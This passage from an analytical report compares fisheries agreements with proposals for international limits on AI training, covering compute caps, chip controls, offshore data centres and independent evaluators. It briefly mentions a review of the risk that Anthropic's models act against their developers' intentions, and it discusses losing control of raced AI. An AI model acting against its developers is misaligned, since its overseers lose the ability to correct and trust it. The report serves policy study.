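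Sharks are a useful comparison because the tuna RFMOs manage many of them too. Only 57 percent of assessed migratory shark stocks and 29 percent of deep-sea stocks are sustainable, according to Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks*. Sharks breed slowly and crews often catch them by accident, so an organization that manages tuna well can still manage sharks poorly.

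The comparison with fish in general also makes tuna agreements look more successful than they are. Many of the other stocks lie within one country's waters but are hardly managed, so the comparison is partly between managed and unmanaged fish rather than between malign and benign problems. Many small tuna stocks also have too little data for a proper assessment, Wyke notes, so the 91 percent figure mostly describes the important ones.

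Conflicting interests, which make a problem "malign", seem to do the most damage when the problem is poorly understood. In one of the collections of cases that Breitmeier and colleagues used, malignancy was decisive only when combined with poor knowledge. The odds of a substantial improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 when a capable organization faced a well-understood problem that was not malign, and 1 to 8 when a weak organization faced a malign, poorly understood one. The main tunas fit this pattern, since scientists assess them regularly. But malignancy was a greater obstacle in the second collection. Experts also coded the cases in hindsight, so they may have rated a problem as more malign because its agreement failed.

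### Why causes are hard to separate

Judging an agreement means estimating what would have happened without it. Young gives a formula for this:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the agreement) ÷ (best possible result − result without the agreement).

Any estimate of how much an agreement achieved depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. Dolphin deaths fell from 15,539 in 1992 to 3,601 in 1993, when limits on deaths per vessel began. If deaths would otherwise have stayed at the 1992 level, the limits achieved 77 percent of the possible reduction. If deaths would have kept falling at the previous year's rate, they would have reached about 8,900 without the limits, which then achieved 60 percent of the possible reduction.

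Governments also tend to adopt many measures together. ICCAT's bluefin reforms, for example, all came within a few years. With only one stock and one sequence of events to study, nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

Reforms often follow a crisis, which makes them look more effective than they are. Suppose a stock drifts at random between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes, and governments act only when it falls below 130,000. Ten years later it will usually be larger, even if the reform did nothing. The bluefin reforms came when the stock was near its low point, so some of the recovery might have happened without them. The halibut quotas may look less effective than they were, because a period of slow growth and few young fish followed them.

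The most convincing evidence comes from cases where one rule changed on a known date and fishers' behaviour changed too soon afterwards for natural changes to explain it. The halibut season lengthened in the first year of individual quotas, and dolphin deaths dropped in the first year of vessel limits. No comparable evidence shows that a single rule restored a fish stock, because stocks take years to respond and other things change in the meantime.

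Well-studied fisheries are also unlikely to be typical, because scientists learn most about valuable, closely monitored stocks, which tend to be better managed. As a rough indication of the difference, sustainable stocks make up 62.4 percent of stocks in FAO's assessment but supply 72.6 percent of the landings, because larger stocks are generally in better condition than the small ones that few people study.

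## What the fisheries record suggests for limits on AI

People usually compare AI with other technologies. A report by RAND, a US research institute, draws on nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Fishing is a less obvious comparison, but scientists have measured the results of fishing agreements for decades. The Mercatus Center's *Governing the Global Fisheries Commons* warns that simple solutions can fail or backfire when they ignore local institutions. If this is a risk when applying lessons from one fishery to another, applying them to AI requires even more care.

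### Which gains from AI are rivalrous?

Only one company or country can be first, so a lead in AI is rivalrous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the AI company Anthropic, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Market share is also rivalrous, but a company that loses share in a growing market can still earn more.

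Chips and electricity are rivalrous in the short run, because two companies can't use the same chip at once. But manufacturers can build more factories, whereas a fish stock has a maximum sustainable catch.

Any number of companies can use a published training method without leaving less of it for others. Safety from a disaster that would reach everyone is shared in the same way. If one company keeps control of a dangerous system, its rivals are safer too. Each company may still leave the safety work to the others, but none loses when another becomes more careful. Agreements to share safety research should therefore be easier to reach than limits on training, except where the research would also help a rival build stronger models.

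### Two plans for an agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would apply minimum standards to the companies, and the organization would check the regulators. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The organization could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Sanctions would then be the default, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid them rather than, as is usual, to impose them.

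A stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
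- Below 10²², it is free of both.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

Other drafts use a similar threshold. The undated *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban AI development above an agreed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and recommends its own threshold.

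### Computing quotas and fishing days

A cap on training is more like the Pacific islands' limit on fishing days than a catch limit. This comparison is an inference and does not come from Scher and colleagues. The islands count days because satellites can track a vessel but cannot measure its catch. Similarly, inspectors can count chips and hours much more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

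The proposed cap applies to each training run separately, so one country's training doesn't reduce how much the others can do. Governments therefore don't have to argue over shares the way the mackerel countries have, but the cap doesn't limit the total amount of training.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests risk-weighted permits for computing. The article's model is the carbon market, but if governments fixed the total number of permits, they would work much like catch shares. If governments then divided the permits by past use, companies would gain by building data centres before the talks, just as fleets gain by fishing hard before a negotiation. The critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces includes $500 billion of computing deals at Anthropic alone. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls them ordinary business,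 but under such a rule they would also give it a claim to a large share of the permits. Alaska avoided this kind of rush in its fisheries with an early cut-off date, which one government could impose by itself.

Permits would also fail to remove the pressure to hurry, which is the main thing catch shares do. A halibut fisherman with a guaranteed share can wait for good weather because the fish will be worth about as much next month, but an AI company with guaranteed computing power would still want to use it before its rivals use theirs.

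### A cap that loosens by itself

Fishing vessels improve, so a fixed number of days can allow more fishing over time. AI algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues note that the abilities a given amount of training produces are rising rapidly. The main difference is speed. In an older stock assessment, skipjack vessels seemed to become about 2 percent more effective a year. At that rate, the amount of fishing a vessel can do in a day would take 35 years to double.

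Suppose instead that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. To hold abilities constant, governments would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² FLOP. In less than seven years, even a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest allowed without approval, would achieve what a run at the proposed cap achieves today.

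A formula agreed in advance could lower the cap on computing power automatically, much as a management procedure adjusts a catch limit. But many fisheries restrict how quickly the catch limit can change. If the cap on computing power could fall by only 20 percent a year while algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, the effective limit would still rise by 60 percent a year.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this, which is much less certain than counting chips. A fisheries treaty with the same aim would have to stop engineers from designing better sonar.

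### What would count as quota inflation?

In 2006, ICCAT's members set a bluefin limit almost twice as high as scientists had advised, and anyone could see the gap. Governments negotiating a limit on AI would have no similar scientific figure to compare it with. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they chose a low threshold for that reason.

Two models already released, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much training compute, respectively, as the proposed cap allows. The bluefin case suggests that negotiators would be tempted to choose a limit that fits what everyone already does. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would let the developers of both models double their training compute. Critics could call that limit inflated, but they would have no agreed estimate to prove it.

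Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

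### Data centres under another flag

An AI company could move its training to a country outside an agreement, much as a shipowner can register a vessel in a country with lax rules. Trager and colleagues worry about weak regulation in some jurisdictions, but the comparison with fishing flags is this report's inference. The incentives are similar because the host country gains tax revenue and investment while most of the danger falls on others.

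But moving a data centre is much harder than changing a ship's flag. It needs thousands of scarce chips and a large power supply, and its owner can't sail it away from inspectors as a ship's owner could. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, whereas a mackerel fleet can grow faster than that.

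Remote access is the weak point, because a company can stay at home and rent computing abroad through a subsidiary. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns AI chips, with a permanent number for each chip. Ships have permanent IMO numbers, but officials have not been able to use them to find out who controls the company that owns a ship.

Trager and colleagues also use the International Maritime Organization as one of their models. Shipping is a mixed precedent, since false flags are common and many registries do little to control their ships. The law of the sea doesn't penalize a registry when a ship under its flag breaks the rules, whereas under Trager and colleagues' plan an uncertified country would lose chips and customers. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail certification for not enforcing its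 laws as well as for having weak ones.

### Chips as the port

Port checks reduced cheating in the Barents Sea because a few governments controlled most of the ports where fish were landed. Advanced chips are an even narrower chokepoint because they come from few suppliers. Both plans rely on that chokepoint, though neither was modeled on port checks.

A fishing crew needs a port after every trip, but a company needs its chip supplier only when it buys chips, so controls on new chips do nothing about those already sold. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections.

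Smuggled chips are also easier to hide than illegal fish. At about $31,000 each, roughly 80 H100s are worth as much as the 1,000 tonnes of illegal cod in the Barents Sea example. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in a low-precision format, the 80 could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. A few truckloads of smuggled chips could therefore defeat a chip control, whereas a port scheme can work well even if some cargoes get through.

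Cloud companies may be easier to use as a chokepoint than ports, because they can cut off a customer without first finding where the customer is. Import bans look weaker, because a customs officer can check the papers for a toothfish but would struggle to tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped design a machine or write its software.

Any trade measure also depends on who controls the market. By 2024, the EU had warned several smaller fishing countries but not China. A certifying organization would face the same difficulty with the United States and China, the countries whose compliance matters most.

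### Who watches the companies?

Anthropic now has something close to onboard observers. In October 2026 it gave METR staff what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on every leading AI company to admit such a team and compared the team to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison with fishing observers is again an inference.

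Earlier reviewers had depended on what Anthropic showed them. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They worked only from the company's internal report, like a fisheries observer who sees the skipper's logbook but not the nets. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

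*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, which cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to those conclusions.

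Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before the new terms, which remove the veto but do not give METR the power to stop a project.

The dolphin programme suggests that this missing power matters a great deal, since observers seem to have made much more difference once their counts could lead to a vessel losing its right to set on dolphins. Vessel owners pay for those observers through a common fund. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace.

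Other companies have also promised outside evaluation. In September 2026, five of them, including OpenAI and Google, joined Anthropic in signing a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation.

Inspectors would probably be better at enforcing a computing cap than at judging a model's safety. They can see whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, but they cannot count danger the way fisheries observers count dead dolphins. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

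### Vetoes and expiry dates

*The Fish That Ate an Agreement* (Kapstein, Maureaud and colleagues, 2023) treats the mackerel dispute as a warning for cooperation on climate change. The dispute also seems relevant to AI, because an agreement that suits the countries leading today may not suit a country that catches up later.

Scher and colleagues try to keep decisions manageable by starting with a council of two, the United States and China. That is far fewer than CCAMLR's 27 members, but either country could presumably still block a change. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. If lowering it requires agreement, the country that wants faster development can refuse, just as China could refuse to renew the krill limits once they had expired.

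The krill dispute suggests reversing the default, so that the cap falls every year unless both countries agree to keep it unchanged. A government might refuse to sign such a treaty, but one that signed would find the rule much harder to undermine later.

A company's own promises are weaker than either kind of treaty, since it can change them without asking anyone. The critic's list includes a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

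### When there may be no next season

Restraint in a fishery can pay because the others can punish a cheat next season. A country that gained a decisive lead in AI might be beyond punishment. In the example of six fishing countries, restraint paid if δ, the value today of a dollar next season, was at least 0.67. Suppose cheating also has a chance w of ending the contest, so that the cheat keeps its higher profit for good. Restraint then pays only if

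δ ≥ 0.67 ÷ (1 − w).

With w at 10 percent, δ has to be at least 0.74. If w is more than about a third, no δ is high enough, so even a government that valued the distant future as much as the present would cheat.

Detection would also have to be much faster than in fisheries, where officials can total up the catch at the end of the season and deduct any excess from next year's quota. At the same chip speed as before, 1,600 hidden H100s, costing about $50 million, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, so the developer would have a finished model before an end-of-season count.

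Officials also could not confiscate that model the way they confiscate a catch. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Seizing the original computers would leave copies elsewhere in use. A depleted fish stock may recover if boats stay away, but no similar measure would remove a published model from circulation.

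*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a personal essay about AI that could match humans generally, compares such AI with overfishing. It argues that fishing countries eventually learn to cooperate because the damage is visible, the gains from cheating shrink and the countries deal with each other repeatedly, but that these conditions need not hold for AI. The point about AI is strong, but the essay is too optimistic about fishing. The mackerel countries have set quotas above the scientific advice every year since 2010, and Canada closed its northern cod fishery only after the stock had collapsed.

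### Does shared danger make restraint easier?

The same essay gives the main argument against its pessimism. If a country that races to build AI is likely to lose control of it, that country may gain nothing by cheating. A fisher who takes extra fish keeps all the money from selling them and bears little of the damage, but an AI disaster could harm the country that cheated as much as everyone else. On this view, limiting AI is a less malign problem than limiting fishing.

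Suppose two rivals each value joint restraint at 60, winning a race at 100 and losing it at 10, and any race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If they value catastrophe at zero, racing while the other holds back is worth 90, so each would cheat. If they value it at minus 500, racing while the other holds back is worth only 40, so each prefers restraint as long as the other does the same.

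But if one side races anyway, the danger already exists, and the other can expect about −41 by staying out and −0.5 by joining in with an even chance of winning. Both restraint and racing can therefore be stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two sides trust each other. Inspection would help a lot, because each side mainly needs to know that the other has stopped.

Both sides also have to believe in the danger. With these numbers, a rival that puts the risk below about 7 percent would still race alone. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, but a government may trust its own more optimistic advisers.

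The heads of rival AI companies have joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei then proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI also wants to pace development. These statements suggest that rivals see a common danger, but company leaders can make them without giving up a lead.

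The northern cod case gives reason to doubt that a country will restrain itself just because it would bear most of the loss. Canada caught most of the fish and so had the most to lose if the stock failed, but its minister still set the catch limit far above the scientists' figure to protect jobs.

### Which measures transfer best?

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each measure depends on conditions AI shares with fishing. The rankings of the first and third measures depend on the assumption that advanced training needs many chips in one place. If better algorithms reduced that number to a few dozen, both would lose most of their value.

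| Rank | Fisheries measure | Counterpart for AI | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port checks | Control of new chips and large cloud services | There are even fewer suppliers than ports, though chips already sold escape |
| 2 | Limits that last until members replace them | A cap that tightens unless members agree otherwise | It depends on the treaty's wording, not on anything special to fish |
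| 3 | Observers on every vessel | Resident inspectors | They can check how companies use chips, but need outside funding and a penalty that follows from their findings |
| 4 | Catch documents and ship numbers | A register of chips and their owners | Chips can carry a permanent number, but copied weights leave no such trail |
| 5 | Management procedures | A formula that lowers the cap | Nobody has an agreed measure of danger to put into it |
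| 6 | Catch shares | Computing permits | They would divide the computing without ending the race to be first |
| 7 | Retaliation next season | Resuming training after a rival cheats | It may come too late, and it adds to the danger |
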